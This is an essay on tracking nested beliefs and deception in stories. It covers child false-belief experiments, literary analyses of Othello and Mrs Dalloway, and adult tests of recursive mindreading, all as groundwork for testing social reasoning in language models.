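# Nested Beliefs and Deception in Stories as a Test of Social Reasoning in Language Models

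## What it means to track who knows what in a story

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason from them. People rely on it in conversation and when reading fiction, because characters act on what they believe, which may be false. In a story about deception, the plot depends on these false beliefs. One character tries to mislead another, and sometimes the writer misleads the reader too. The reader has to remember which characters have been deceived and which have not.

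Psychologists have used short stories of this kind for more than forty years to study when children begin to understand belief. In the 2020s, researchers began giving the same stories to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn by predicting what comes next in enormous quantities of text. Large models often answer well, but Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that researchers disagree about what the answers show. A model may be working out what each character believes, or it may have met so many versions of the puzzle in its training text that it can just complete the pattern.

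That doubt goes back to the 1978 paper that introduced the term. David Premack and Guy Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of an actor struggling with a problem, such as a banana out of reach, and let her choose among photographs of possible solutions. *The lazy mindreader* (van Duijn, 2016) recounts that Sarah chose well when the actor was her favourite trainer, but quite consistently chose photographs in which things went wrong when the actor was somebody she knew less well. Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that she attributed a purpose to the actor, because the actor's identity should not have mattered if she had only imagined herself in the same situation. But they granted that association might be enough in familiar situations, with the animal filling in the missing piece of a sequence it knew.

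### Maxi and the chocolate

A test of whether someone understands belief needs a case where a belief differs from the facts. From here on, a false belief means a character's or reader's belief that does not match the facts of the story. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built their 1983 experiment around one. A boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves the room. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

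He will look in the cupboard, but young children say the drawer. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, children heard two such stories, and none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place both times, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since when the four- to six-year-olds were wrong, they had forgotten where the chocolate was at first in only about 20% of cases. Psychologists now call any test of this form a false-belief task.

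Retellings usually stop there, but Wimmer and Perner's story continues. Maxi now wants either to deceive a rival about where the chocolate is or to tell a friend the truth, and the child has to say where he will send them. Maxi still thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard, so he will send a rival to the drawer, where it really is, and a friend to the cupboard. A child who remembers Maxi's intention but reasons from the real location will get both answers backwards. Of the children who had said that Maxi would look in the cupboard, 85% also got this part right, regardless of age.

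The question about the friend helps identify children who answer the question about the rival correctly by luck. A child who doesn't understand false belief might answer every question with the chocolate's actual location. That child would correctly say that Maxi will send his rival to the drawer, but would give the same answer about the friend and be wrong. Nonnenmacher, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of Mind in Pre-school Aged Children*, used a version with no friend, only a brother whom Maxi deceives, so they counted a correct answer about the brother only if the child had also said correctly where Maxi himself would look.

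In all these versions, the experimenter tells the children that Maxi means to deceive. Wimmer and Perner gave another group a story that left the plan unstated. The children saw two characters with conflicting goals, heard one of them make a convenient remark, and had to judge whether it was a lie. Children aged four to five recognised the lie 28% of the time, and those aged five to six did so 94% of the time. The 28% is not directly comparable with the 85%, which covers only children who had passed the first question. Still, detecting an unstated plan to deceive is a different task from following a stated one, and the difference will matter for language models too.

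### Beliefs about beliefs

A child has to work out one belief to say where Maxi will look. To follow many plots, a reader has to work out a nested belief, which is a belief about someone else's belief, to any depth. *Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Acts*, a study of children's communication, contains a Maxi story that requires this. Maxi and Bobby are in the kitchen when their mother brings in some chocolate. Maxi may have some after he has walked the dog. While he is out, their mother takes the chocolate to a neighbour, and Bobby knows it. Maxi then finds out too, without Bobby knowing. When Bobby goes to look for Maxi, their mother says that Maxi has gone to get some chocolate. The question is where Bobby will go.

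Bobby goes to the kitchen because he thinks that Maxi thinks the chocolate is there. By this point neither of them has a false belief about the chocolate, but Bobby is wrong about what Maxi believes.

A child who answers "to the neighbour's" might be reasoning from where the chocolate is or from where Maxi believes it is. Both lead to the same wrong answer, so the answer does not reveal which one the child used. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* avoids this problem with seventeen stories, some with three locations and some with three goals, in which the facts, a single character's belief and the nested belief all point to different answers. A wrong answer then shows whether the child reasoned from the facts or from a single character's belief. In *Lügenerwerb und Geschichten vom Lügen*, a German study of lying in children's books, Kümmerling-Meibauer and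 Meibauer write that children understand false beliefs about facts at roughly three and a half to four years, and nested ones, about someone else's belief, at around six.

A reader can skip a step in a chain of causes but not a layer of nested belief. In an example from van Duijn, it is raining, so some people are inside, so they have time to talk. Without the middle step, it is still true that they have time to talk because it is raining. But if Bobby believes that Maxi believes the chocolate is in the kitchen, it does not follow that Bobby believes it is there, and in this case he knows it is not.

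A reader also cannot freely swap one description for another inside a belief, even when both fit the same person. Plots that involve a disguise depend on this. If the author of *Macbeth* was born in Stratford, so was the author of *Hamlet*, because they are the same man. But John may believe the first and not the second if he does not know that one man wrote both plays.

### Lies, misleading truths and double bluffs

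From here on, deception means intentionally leading someone to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. A deceiver therefore needs some theory of mind. Following Wimmer and Perner, Keller and Eisenmann argue that the victim's false belief is a sub-goal in the deceiver's plan, and that nobody can intend someone to hold a false belief without understanding that other people can have one.

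Lying is only one way to deceive. Under the standard philosophical definition, a liar says something he or she believes is false and intends to deceive by it. *Lying and Deception* sets out this definition and then considers objections to it. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* distinguishes lying from deceiving people with true but misleading statements, with actions that give a false impression, or by withholding information so that they draw the wrong conclusion. Silence can therefore deceive, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, it is normally not a lie because a lie requires a statement.

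Three short examples, in which the chocolate is in the cupboard, Maxi knows it, and his brother asks him where it is:

- Maxi says, "It's in the drawer." This is a lie.
- Maxi says, "I saw Mum put something in the drawer." She did, but it was a spoon. This is a true but misleading statement.
- Maxi knows that his brother never believes him. He says, "It's in the cupboard," and his brother marches off to the drawer. This is a double bluff: a truth told in the expectation that the hearer will take it for a lie.

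In each case the brother ends up with a planted belief, which is a false belief that one character deliberately causes in another. Only the first case involves a statement that Maxi thinks is false, so a reader who checks characters' words against the facts would detect the deception only in that case.

Wimmer and Perner's mistaken Maxi is an odder case. He says "the drawer" to deceive his brother, believing it is false, but it is true. Kümmerling-Meibauer and Meibauer would call him a liar, since on their account a speaker who intends to deceive lies even when the words happen to be true. Not everyone agrees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists whether lies must be false as an open question. By the definition of deception above, Maxi does deceive his brother, because the brother comes to believe something that Maxi thinks is false, though many people would prefer to call it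 a failed attempt. The brother's new belief is true, so a reader who looks only at that belief will see nothing wrong.

Philosophers dispute whether merely keeping someone from learning a truth is deception. In this report, it counts as deception only if the person forms or keeps a false belief as a result. If Maxi eats the chocolate before his brother learns it exists, he has been secretive but has not deceived him.

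### Why "fifth order" does not always mean the same thing

Researchers measure the depth of a nested belief in orders. The scale comes from debates about animal minds, and its best-known version is by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his scheme, a first-order system has beliefs and desires about the world but none about beliefs and desires. A creature that wants another to believe it is hungry is second-order, and one that wants another to believe that it believes it is alone is third-order.

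Researchers count the levels of nested belief differently. Consider the sentence "Mary believes that Bill believes that Will is a sailor." Peter Kinderman and colleagues, who tested how deeply adults can follow such chains in 1998, count only the characters' states and get two. James Stiller and Robin Dunbar, who ran similar tests in 2007, also count the person considering the sentence, as in "I know that Mary believes that Bill believes", and get three. Van Duijn notes that fifth order in Stiller and Dunbar's count is therefore fourth order in Kinderman's. A human limit near the fifth order in one count and near the fourth in the other both amount to about four characters, though readers could mistake the difference for a disagreement. Van Duijn's thesis uses both conventions. The first chapter leaves the observer out, and the second, which first appeared as a separate article with two co-authors,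 includes the observer.

The literary scholar Lisa Zunshine adds, in *Style Brings in Mental States* (Zunshine, 2011), that the number of mental states does not have to equal the number of people. "I used to think that I would hate *The Da Vinci Code*" has two levels but only one person, and someone reflecting on their own past and future states of mind can reach the fifth level alone. The sentence about Mary and Bill has two levels. The reader's mental state usually isn't counted unless the text involves the reader. When the narrator of Henry Fielding's *Tom Jones* reminds "the Reader" that Mr Allworthy imagined Tom had suffered innocently, Zunshine counts three states, because the narrator wants the reader to understand what Allworthy believes.

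| Who is counting | "Mary believes that Bill believes that Will is a sailor" | What "fifth order" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Kinderman and colleagues | 2 | five states of characters |
| Stiller and Dunbar | 3 | four states of characters, plus the observer's |
| Zunshine | 2 | five states, possibly all one person's |

From here on, order means the number of characters' mental states in a chain, not counting the reader's. "Anna thinks Ben thinks" is second order. A character who appears twice counts twice, as in Dennett's examples. So a plain lie is second order (Maxi wants his brother to believe something), and a double bluff is at least third (Maxi wants his brother to think that Maxi believes the chocolate is in the drawer). Figures from studies that count the reader are given with the reader subtracted, or with a warning. Order depends on how the chain is worded and can overstate how much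 reasoning a question requires, so some researchers prefer an "effective order" based on the events of the story.

### Told, fooled or targeted

The same deception can involve a character's mind in different ways. In the earlier example, Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard, but it is in the drawer. He says "the drawer" to get rid of his brother.

When the narrator tells the reader everything, the reader knows both the facts and the scheme, as the audience of *Othello* does for most of the play. The reader then reasons from what each character saw to what each believes, and from there to what each will do. The main danger is attributing the reader's own knowledge to a character, which is the mistake three-year-olds make in false-belief tests.

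If Maxi tells the story himself and mentions only how readily he told his brother where to look, the reader becomes the one deceived. This is misdirection, which means arranging a text so that its reader expects or believes something untrue about the story. Maxi is also an unreliable narrator, meaning one whose account the reader has reason to doubt, whether or not the narrator means to mislead. Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* is a famous case. Nothing marks the false belief as false, because the reader, who would have to mark it, is the one who holds it. The reader has to notice that something is missing, ask what the writer wants readers to think, and go back over scenes that seemed settled.

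The brother is a participant in the story and the target of Maxi's scheme. He hears "the drawer" from a boy who wants the chocolate for himself, and he must infer Maxi's hidden intention from his words and motives. Maxi could give the same answer if he were being honest, lying or double-bluffing, and the brother has to act before he knows which. If he opens the drawer and sees the chocolate, he may wrongly conclude that Maxi can be trusted. Unlike a reader, he can ask another question or set a trap, but Maxi can adjust to those. Players of hidden-role games such as Avalon are in the same position as the brother.

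Doing well in one position therefore doesn't guarantee doing well in another. A reader who knows the scheme can reason from the lie, while the target has to discover it. Someone could work out every consequence of a stated lie and never suspect an unstated one. Conversely, a wary player might catch liars by noticing contradictions or asking who stands to gain, without working out any nested beliefs.

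Studies suggest that children can take part in a deception yet wrongly answer questions about what the deceived person believes. Counihan (2002), in *What do four-year-olds have in common with Frege?*, reports a pilot study with eleven Dutch preschoolers, nearly all under four. When the teacher left the room, an experimenter hid with each child in a play tent and asked whether the teacher had seen them hide. All but one said no, some of them with delight. The experimenter then asked where the teacher thought they were, and almost every child answered "here" or "in the tent".

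Michael Chandler, Anna Fritz and Suzanne Hala had already argued for watching what children do. In *Small-scale deceit* (1989), they observed fifty children aged two and a half to five playing a hide-and-seek board game, looking for deceptive strategies the children used of their own accord. In their view, the standard task confuses having beliefs about beliefs with "the altogether different ability to comment upon this understanding".

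The complaint is fair, but it does not settle what the hiding children understood. A child can learn the routine of hide-and-seek without thinking about the seeker's beliefs. These children were also the deceivers, so we can infer little from their behaviour about how well they would have done as targets. They may also have been answering a different question from the one the adults meant. One boy in Counihan's study kept switching between "here" and "hidden", as if someone had asked him only where he was.

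## How fiction makes schemes and nested beliefs easy to follow

Shakespeare's *Othello* has a more complicated plot than Maxi's story, which involves a handful of characters and one piece of chocolate. A schemer manipulates a general, the general's wife and lieutenant, and a gullible gentleman, yet audiences have followed the play for centuries. In laboratory tests, adults start to fail on chains of belief no deeper than the ones in this play. Literary scholars have tried to explain this difference by studying the texts themselves.

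Robin Dunbar, who ran one of those tests with James Stiller, has used *Othello* to show how much a writer can demand of an audience. In his account, the audience has to believe that Iago wants Othello to imagine that Desdemona is in love with Cassio. Dunbar calls this fourth order, or third without the audience. Shakespeare had to go one level further, because he had to intend the audience to believe all this. Dunbar thinks this helps explain why good writers are so rare. He suggests that they can cope with sixth or seventh order, which leaves four or five levels for the characters after subtracting the writer and the audience.

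In *The Secret Life of Literature*, Zunshine (2022) puts the usual depth lower but argues that novels, plays and narrative poems cannot work at all without third-level embedding, and that their readers process it constantly. She says it is so common in novels from the last three hundred years that finding a case is unremarkable. Her first example is Tom Sawyer whitewashing the fence. Tom wants his friends to think that he enjoys the job, which makes three nested states of mind (wanting, thinking and enjoying).

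Another of Zunshine's third-level examples is Iago wanting Othello to think that Desdemona loves Cassio. She and Dunbar differ on this example only over whether to count the audience, but they disagree about how deeply people nest thoughts in everyday life. Dunbar thinks people seldom go much beyond third order, while Zunshine says second, with both counts including the thinker's own mental state. Zunshine therefore sees fiction as much denser in nested thoughts than ordinary conversation.

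### Why schemes tend to have three layers

Zunshine argues for the third level mainly by removing layers from a plot and seeing what is lost. In one ancient tale, a man has killed a woman's husband and presses her to marry him. She pretends to agree to a secret affair and has him come to her at night, alone and muffled up, so that she can take revenge. "She wants him" has one state of mind and is false. "He thinks she wants him" has two and gives only the deceived man's view. Describing the plot takes three, as in "She wants him to think that she wants him."

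This also explains why deception produces so many third-order chains. A plain lie like Maxi's has only two layers, but a lie about what somebody feels or intends has a third, and many fictional schemers tell such lies.

But the argument shows only how many layers a correct one-sentence summary needs. A reader doesn't have to hold them all in a single thought. A reader who knows that the widow hates the man, and separately knows that he thinks she wants him, can predict that he will come and regret it.

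Zunshine's working hypothesis is that the older a work is, the more likely its third-level embeddings are to come from one character deceiving another. Later writers also create them through shame, self-deception and narrators with odd motives. Her clearest case is Russian literature. In a tale from about 1490, Prince Drakula wants the Turkish king to think that Drakula intends to become his vassal, so the king lets Drakula's army deep into his territory. In another early tale, a dragon takes on the appearance of a prince. French and English novels arrived in translation in the 1760s, and Russian writers soon began to create embeddings from complicated emotions as well as deception.

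Chinese fiction fits the hypothesis less well. "Ying-ying's Story" used subtler means some five hundred years before the fourteenth-century *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, which relies mostly on schemes. Zunshine acknowledges this, and also that too few ancient texts survive to establish a firm history. She supports the hypothesis with selected examples rather than counts, so it remains a suggestion.

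Zunshine is more useful on why readers enjoy deception. She borrows an idea from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think that humans evolved a mechanism for spotting people who take a benefit without doing what is required in return. Zunshine suggests that fictional cheats trigger it too. She writes that we are certain Othello is wrong about Desdemona because we have been checking Iago's allegations against what we know of Desdemona's feelings. That may well be right, but it makes the reader's job sound easier than the long chains of nested beliefs suggest, since the reader only has to compare the allegations with the facts Shakespeare supplies.

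Characters differ in how well they read each other. Zunshine cites research in which people in weaker social positions read minds more actively and accurately, even when an experimenter had only assigned them a subordinate role. Writers can copy this pattern or reverse it. Jane Austen copies it in *Mansfield Park*, where the poor relation Fanny Price notices more than her rich cousins do. In one scene, Henry Crawford wants to find out why Fanny shook her head at him. Her cousin Edmund sees this and retreats behind a newspaper to leave them alone. Fanny sees what Edmund is doing, while her aunt, Lady Bertram, who is sitting beside her, notices none of it.

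Zunshine thinks that writers who reverse the pattern by giving deeper insight to characters of higher rank may be revealing an anxiety about class. She explains some differences by something other than rank. In *War and Peace*, Tolstoy gives the Russian commander Kutuzov far subtler thoughts about other people than he gives Napoleon, and she attributes this to patriotism. A character who thinks in many layers can still be wrong, as Austen's Emma regularly is in her elaborate theories about who loves whom.

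Iago would fit the first pattern, as an ensign who understands his general far better than the general understands him. A perceptive character like this also saves the reader work. Readers don't have to piece together what Henry, Edmund and Fanny each notice, because Austen shows Fanny noticing it. Iago himself tells the audience what he has noticed and what he plans to do about it.

### Iago's plan, layer by layer

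Iago wants revenge because Othello has made Cassio his lieutenant instead of him. In the second act, Iago stages a brawl in which Cassio, drunk, wounds a man, and Othello dismisses Cassio. Iago then advises Cassio to ask Desdemona, Othello's wife, to plead for him. Iago intends to make Othello suspicious of her reasons for pleading.

Van Duijn analysed this scheme with Ineke Sluiter and Arie Verhagen in a 2015 article. They sum up the situation in one sentence, roughly that Iago wants Cassio to believe that Desdemona wants Othello to believe that Cassio did not mean to disturb the peace. Few people could take that in at a first hearing. It is easier from the inside out:

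1. Cassio did not mean to disturb the peace.
2. Othello might come to believe this, though at the moment he is angry.
3. Desdemona wants Othello to believe it, so she will plead for Cassio.
4. Cassio believes that Desdemona wants this, so he will go to her.
5. Iago wants Cassio to believe it, so he recommends her help.

That makes five layers of characters' minds, or six with the audience.

This long chain contains no planted belief. Cassio is right that Desdemona will take his side, and what she wants Othello to believe is true. Iago boasts that his advice is honest, and the advice is sensible. The deception happens in two shorter chains, both third order. Iago wants Cassio to think that Iago wants to help him, and he wants Othello to think that Desdemona loves Cassio. The depth of the longest chain in a plot is therefore a poor measure of how hard the deception is to follow.

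Shakespeare never asks the audience to take in all five layers at once. According to van Duijn and his co-authors, no single sentence in the play embeds more than three states of mind. They argue that sentence grammar works well for two layers and perhaps three, and that beyond that "narrative takes over", with a series of simple scenes building up a situation that would be very unwieldy to summarise in one sentence.

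They found a similar limit in ordinary language. The Corpus of Spoken Dutch contains ten million words, nine million from sources such as conversations, business negotiations, radio reports and lectures, and one million from fiction read aloud. It has thousands of sentences with one or two embedded clauses built on a verb of thinking or saying, such as "believe" or "suspect". Fewer than five sentences have three such clauses, and none has four. The count covers one language and one kind of grammatical construction, so it would miss a nested belief spread over two sentences, which is how the three scholars think people express such beliefs. The figures show that speakers and writers rarely pack many minds into one sentence, but they don't measure how many minds a listener can follow.

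### How Shakespeare spreads the work

Van Duijn, Sluiter and Verhagen describe six strategies that help an audience keep track of the characters' minds. They admit that the six overlap.

First, characterisation makes nested beliefs easier to follow. "Iago wants Othello to believe that Cassio loves Desdemona" is easier to follow than "A person wants another person to believe that a third person loves a fourth", even for someone who has never heard of the characters. By the second act, the audience also knows some of each character's history. Some of that history comes from other characters, so the audience has to allow for the source. For example, the audience first hears about Cassio from Iago, who calls him a bookish theorist with no experience of battle. This description also shows how Iago feels about Cassio.

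Shifts of viewpoint let the audience see one event as different characters see it. When Othello demands to know who started the brawl, Iago protests that he would rather lose his tongue than harm Cassio, then gives an account that harms Cassio. Like Maxi's remark about the spoon, the account is true but misleading, because it leaves out Iago's own part and makes Cassio look worse than he was. The audience has watched Iago set up the brawl, so they can understand the speech both as Iago means it and as Othello takes it.

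The three scholars use "framing" to mean the use of situations that everyone already knows. In a story about adultery, for instance, the audience expects that two people are married, one of them loves somebody else, and the lovers don't want the husband or wife to know. The lovers' wish is already a nested state of mind, and the audience understands it without explanation. Iago's scheme is to get Othello to see a friendship as an affair. Once the audience understands this, they can predict how Othello will interpret almost anything Desdemona does, without working out each new belief from the beginning.

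Dividing a story into episodes limits how many characters' beliefs the reader has to follow at once. Most scenes bring together only a few characters and change only their beliefs. Later scenes can refer to the result in a few words. Early in the play, Iago and Roderigo, the gullible gentleman, discuss at length why they hate Othello. When Iago needs Roderigo's help again, he only has to allude to that conversation.

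Shakespeare also manages time to suit the plot. The main action takes two nights and two days, so the victims have little chance to compare what Iago has told each of them. But this also leaves no time for the affair that Othello comes to believe in. M. R. Ridley, who edited the play, thought that Shakespeare hid this problem by hinting at a much longer period in the background. If he was right, the audience can follow who knows what partly because they don't notice that the timeline is inconsistent.

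The clearest of the six is redundancy. The whole plan depends on Cassio's visit to Desdemona, and the audience hears of the visit five times. Iago recommends it, and Cassio agrees and repeats that he will go to her in the morning. After he leaves, Iago mentions it twice more in a soliloquy, and then Cassio makes the visit.

In the soliloquy Iago also goes through the rest of the plan in order. Desdemona will be easy to persuade, and Othello loves her so much that he would do anything for her. While she pleads for Cassio, Iago will "pour this pestilence into his ear", and the harder she tries to help Cassio, the less Othello will trust her. Each step concerns one or two people. By the end, the one person who knows the whole scheme has told the audience what every victim will do and why.

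This is a convincing description of the play, but it doesn't settle how the audience follows the plot. The strategies might make a five-layer thought easier to form, or they might make it unnecessary. Van Duijn and his co-authors mostly write as if the first were true, since they speak of supporting the audience's ability to process many layers. The soliloquy suggests the second at least as strongly. To be ready for the third act, a spectator only has to remember a few thoughts, none of them deeply nested, such as that Cassio will ask, Desdemona will plead, Othello will get jealous, and Iago wants all this.

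### The fountain pen in *Mrs Dalloway*

A dispute about a short passage in Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* concerns the same question. Lady Bruton has invited Richard Dalloway and Hugh Whitbread to lunch because she wants help with a letter to the *Times*. Hugh takes out a silver fountain pen and tells them that it has done twenty years' service and that the makers see no reason why it should ever wear out. Richard feels that this is somehow to Hugh's credit. Hugh begins to write, and as Lady Bruton watches him turn her muddled thoughts into grammatical sentences, she feels that the editor is bound to respect them.

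In her 2006 book *Why We Read Fiction*, Zunshine paraphrased the passage as a series of nested mental states: Woolf wants readers to see that Richard realises that Hugh wants his companions to think that, because the makers trust the pen, the editors will respect and publish what it writes. Zunshine argued that readers have to process several chains of at least five levels here, on the spot and without pencil and paper. This might be why some people are afraid of Woolf and why others, who like having their abilities stretched, enjoy her.

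Even the number of levels is uncertain. Zunshine counts six, and van Duijn counts seven because he treats Woolf's intention and the reader's recognition as separate levels. Without Woolf and the reader, five states of mind remain. But the makers' trust and the editors' respect are at the same level, one as the reason for the other, so the longest chain is only fourth order.

Van Duijn's more serious objection is that the stack misrepresents the scene. In a nested sentence, everything after "Richard realises" is part of what Richard realises. But Woolf gives no hint of what Richard expects the editor to think. Lady Bruton is the one who forms an expectation about the editor, as she watches Hugh write, and Woolf doesn't show whether she notices that Hugh is showing off. The viewpoint moves from the narrator to Hugh, then to Richard, then to Lady Bruton. The makers' opinion is part of Hugh's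 story, the editor's opinion is part of what Lady Bruton hopes for, and neither opinion depends on the other.

He calls the result a "thoughtscape", a network of viewpoints in which some are nested but many are simply side by side. On this view, the narrator does most of the mindreading, so readers can enjoy the range of viewpoints with little effort. He agrees with Zunshine that Hugh wants to impress the others and that Richard is in some way aware of it. But readers can't tell from the passage alone whether Richard is impressed by Hugh or sees through him.

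Van Duijn uses Haruki Murakami's novel *Colorless Tsukuru Tazaki and His Years of Pilgrimage* to show that layers need not be hard to follow. The narrator relates what Tsukuru hears from his friend Haida, who is repeating what his father told him about the father's own youth. Five or six layers are open at once, but most of the time readers only need to know whether "Haida" means the father or the son. Van Duijn thinks adding a story told by the grandfather would hardly make the passage harder to follow.

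This is a good argument against counting layers, but it works so well because nobody in the example is deceiving anybody. Readers don't need to keep the layers separate as long as the tellers agree. If the father had lied to his son, and the son had seen through the lie but repeated it to Tsukuru anyway, readers would have to keep track of what each of the three men believed. Such cases are common in stories about deception, so van Duijn's relaxed reader may find those stories harder to follow than Murakami's.

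Zunshine has since moved some way towards his view. In her 2022 book she compares paraphrases like these to skeletons, which have the structure of a living body but none of its charm. She would remove at least one level from the sentence about Iago and Cassio, and she thinks even Henry James can do plenty with three levels. She also considers that propositions about mental states may play no role in reading, and that people may think of layers only when they describe what they have read. But she still insists that readers track nested intentions in some form, because otherwise they could not catch a writer's irony. Both scholars rely on their own readings of Woolf's passage, so their dispute about what other readers do with it is unresolved.

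### What the depth of a paraphrase measures

While planning the first meeting of the two lovers in *The Price of Salt*, Patricia Highsmith wrote in her diary, "I know she knows I am terrified". Zunshine compares this with the published scene, which has no such sentence. Instead, a shop assistant looks up, meets a customer's eyes and cannot look away, while another customer has to repeat a question. Some readers may reconstruct the nested thought from the diary, but those who just see that the two women are attracted to each other may understand the next page equally well.

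A story can imply a long chain of nested beliefs and desires that readers follow without working through each layer. A person or language model can therefore answer a question about the story correctly with fewer layers of reasoning than a paraphrase of it contains. For example, a test might ask whether Iago wants Cassio to believe that Desdemona wants to help him. The question has three layers, but anyone who remembers Iago's advice to Cassio can answer it.

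Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Van Duijn and his co-authors suspect that people in laboratory tests who fail the questions with the most levels of nested belief may have understood the story but been confused by the question's grammar.

Readers do not always agree on how many layers a text has. With Douglas Whalen, Michael Holquist and others, Zunshine trained people to count the mental states in 84 short vignettes written for the study. Their counts matched the researchers' exactly about 75% of the time and came within one layer 94% of the time. With twelve sentences from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, they agreed on only about half. Graduate students of literature sometimes found more mental states than other readers did. Zunshine concludes that readers construct the layers from the context they bring, rather than simply finding them in the text. The participants had been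 taught to look for layers, however, so they may have found more than they would notice when reading for pleasure.

Zunshine also predicted that a computer program could count the layers in popular novels whose characters announce what they want, fear and suspect. She expected it to fail on *Dream of the Red Chamber*, the eighteenth-century Chinese classic, where the word "this" in front of a rival's name can convey a girl's jealousy. She was imagining software that searches for words such as "want" and "wonder", and language models can do more than that, so we can learn little about them from her prediction. Her distinction between stated and implied thoughts is still useful to anyone who writes test stories, because a reader can answer a question about a stated thought just by finding the right sentence.

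*Othello* belongs to both kinds. Iago deceives everyone on stage but explains his plan to the audience so thoroughly that a correct answer about it may show only that someone heard his explanation. A language model has an additional advantage because its training data probably includes many summaries of the plot and essays about it.

Close reading can show what help a writer provides, but not which parts of that help readers use, how much effort they make, or whether they form the nested belief at all. The long success of *Othello* shows that people understand enough to enjoy it, but not that they could say, halfway through, what Cassio thinks Desdemona wants. Van Duijn, Sluiter and Verhagen propose an experiment in which researchers would write several versions of the same excerpt, changing one strategy at a time, and measure how well readers keep track of the characters' minds. One version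 of *Othello* could leave out the soliloquy, and another could replace the jealous husband with a situation that has no familiar script. If readers did just as well without the soliloquy, they could not have been depending on Iago to explain his plan.

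## How deep human readers can follow

Psychologists who test how many layers of nested belief people can follow have mostly used short stories they wrote themselves, and their results differ widely. In one experiment, students got about 90% of questions right, including questions seven layers deep. In another, adults answering questions five layers deep scored barely above chance. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers wrote the questions.

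### Emma's lie

In 1998, Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall gave 77 undergraduates five short stories about social situations. After each story, the students chose between pairs of statements. Some pairs tested their understanding of what the characters thought about one another, and others tested their memory of facts. Van Duijn reports in his thesis that errors about the characters' thoughts rose steeply at fifth order, while errors about facts did not. This suggested that nested beliefs are hard for some reason other than the number of details to remember.

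James Stiller and Dunbar used the same kind of test in 2007. In one of their stories, which van Duijn reprints, Emma works in a greengrocer's and wants a pay rise. Her friend Jenny suggests that she tell the boss the local chemist wants to hire her, and Emma does. The boss suspects a lie and says he will think about it. He then asks the chemist, who says he has not offered Emma a job. The next day the boss refuses the pay rise and tells Emma she can take the job at the chemist's instead.

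Participants heard the story and then chose between statements such as these:

- "Emma thought the boss believed that the chemist wanted her to work for him"
- "Emma thought the boss knew that the chemist had not offered her a job"

The statement about what the boss believed is presumably the right one, because Emma told the lie to make him believe it and nobody tells her that he has checked. Participants who attribute their own knowledge to Emma will choose the other statement. Someone who thinks harder about her might choose it too, because she could well guess that the boss has found her out when he tells her to go and work for the chemist. The statements also differ in depth, since one contains three states of mind and the other two.

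The levels at which Stiller and Dunbar's participants first failed formed a bell curve that peaked around fourth order, or fifth in their count, which includes the reader. The claim that people manage about five levels is based on results like these. The 1998 experiment fits them well, since its students could follow four characters' states of mind but had trouble with five.

Other researchers have found the same pattern, and people with high scores tend to have more close friends for support. But Van Duijn doubts that the test resembles everyday mindreading, and offers two other explanations for the link. Long nested questions may be like the rare moments when a conversation breaks down and people have to work out who misunderstood whom. Or high scorers may be good at guessing what answer the experimenter wants, which is a social skill too.

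### Did Henry mean to mislead Sam?

Some questions in these tests have no clear answer. In one story, Sam needs a post office, and his colleague Henry, the office prankster, sends him to one that has moved. Sam wonders whether Henry tricked him. Another colleague, Pete, thinks that's unlikely, and readers never learn what Henry intended.

In an unpublished study by Rachel Brown, 25 people heard this story twice and judged statements about it as true or false. Brown told them to answer "false" if they could not tell. Twenty-three people answered "false" to "Henry wanted to play a trick", which the story leaves open, and Brown counted that answer as correct. The story also leaves open whether Henry knew that Sam believed he knew where the post office was, but Brown counted "true" as correct for that statement. Eight people answered "false", perhaps because they lost track of the third-order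 chain or perhaps because they followed the instructions.

O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, examined a full set of questions that Dunbar had sent them. They judged that, of the 50 questions about mental states, seven had no answer in the story and another 13 were several shallow questions joined together. For example, a supposedly fourth-order question about who Simon imagines wants to marry whom breaks into three claims, none deeper than second order.

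The memory questions are also a poor comparison, because people can often reject a false statement by spotting one wrong detail. One statement in Brown's test is that Sam found the post office closed and couldn't buy a tax disc for Pete. Van Duijn points out that anyone who remembers that Sam wanted the disc for himself can reject the statement without checking the rest. People can't check an unbroken chain of beliefs piece by piece, which may explain part of the gap between belief and memory questions.

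### Acted scenes and seven layers

O'Grady, Kliesch and their co-authors suspected that people do better when they watch a social situation than when they hear someone describe it. They wrote four stories, each with up to seven layers in the plot, and filmed each one twice, once with actors and once with a single storyteller. They also filmed the questions both ways. Each question was a pair of short videos, only one of which fitted the story.

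The 66 participants, all Edinburgh students, could replay a story as often as they liked before moving on to the questions, but not afterwards. They got about 90% of all questions right, with hardly any decline from the first level to the seventh. (O'Grady and colleagues don't count the viewer, so these levels are the same as orders here.) But the students became less confident in their answers about mental states as the chains got longer.

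The advantage of acting was less clear. After a storyteller's version, students did equally well with acted and spoken questions. After an acted version, they did worse with spoken questions, the hardest combination. O'Grady and her colleagues note that one classic false-belief task for children uses this combination, with dolls acting out the story and an adult asking the question. The better evidence for their idea is that students replayed the question videos more as the levels rose, except when the questions were acted scenes about mental states.

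The scores are remarkable, but they may not show seven-layer reasoning. In one of the stories, John likes Sheila, and Sheila wants him to keep thinking that she hasn't noticed. Amy knows about this plan, and the question is whether Victor knows that Amy knows. The full chain is sixth order. In one acted answer, Victor says Amy came by and told him everything, and in the other, he is surprised that Amy knew.

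O'Grady and her co-authors argue that because the paired statements differ only in whether Victor knows, students have to understand everything after that in the statement. Van Duijn replies that students only need to remember whether Victor has heard about the situation. They can think of Sheila's secret as "it all", he argues, without working out who intends whom to think what. For the question with the longest chain, he says it is enough to remember one of the last lines of the acted story, in which Megan promises to tell Lauren the whole thing that night.

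### Where does Peter think Mary thinks the drawing is?

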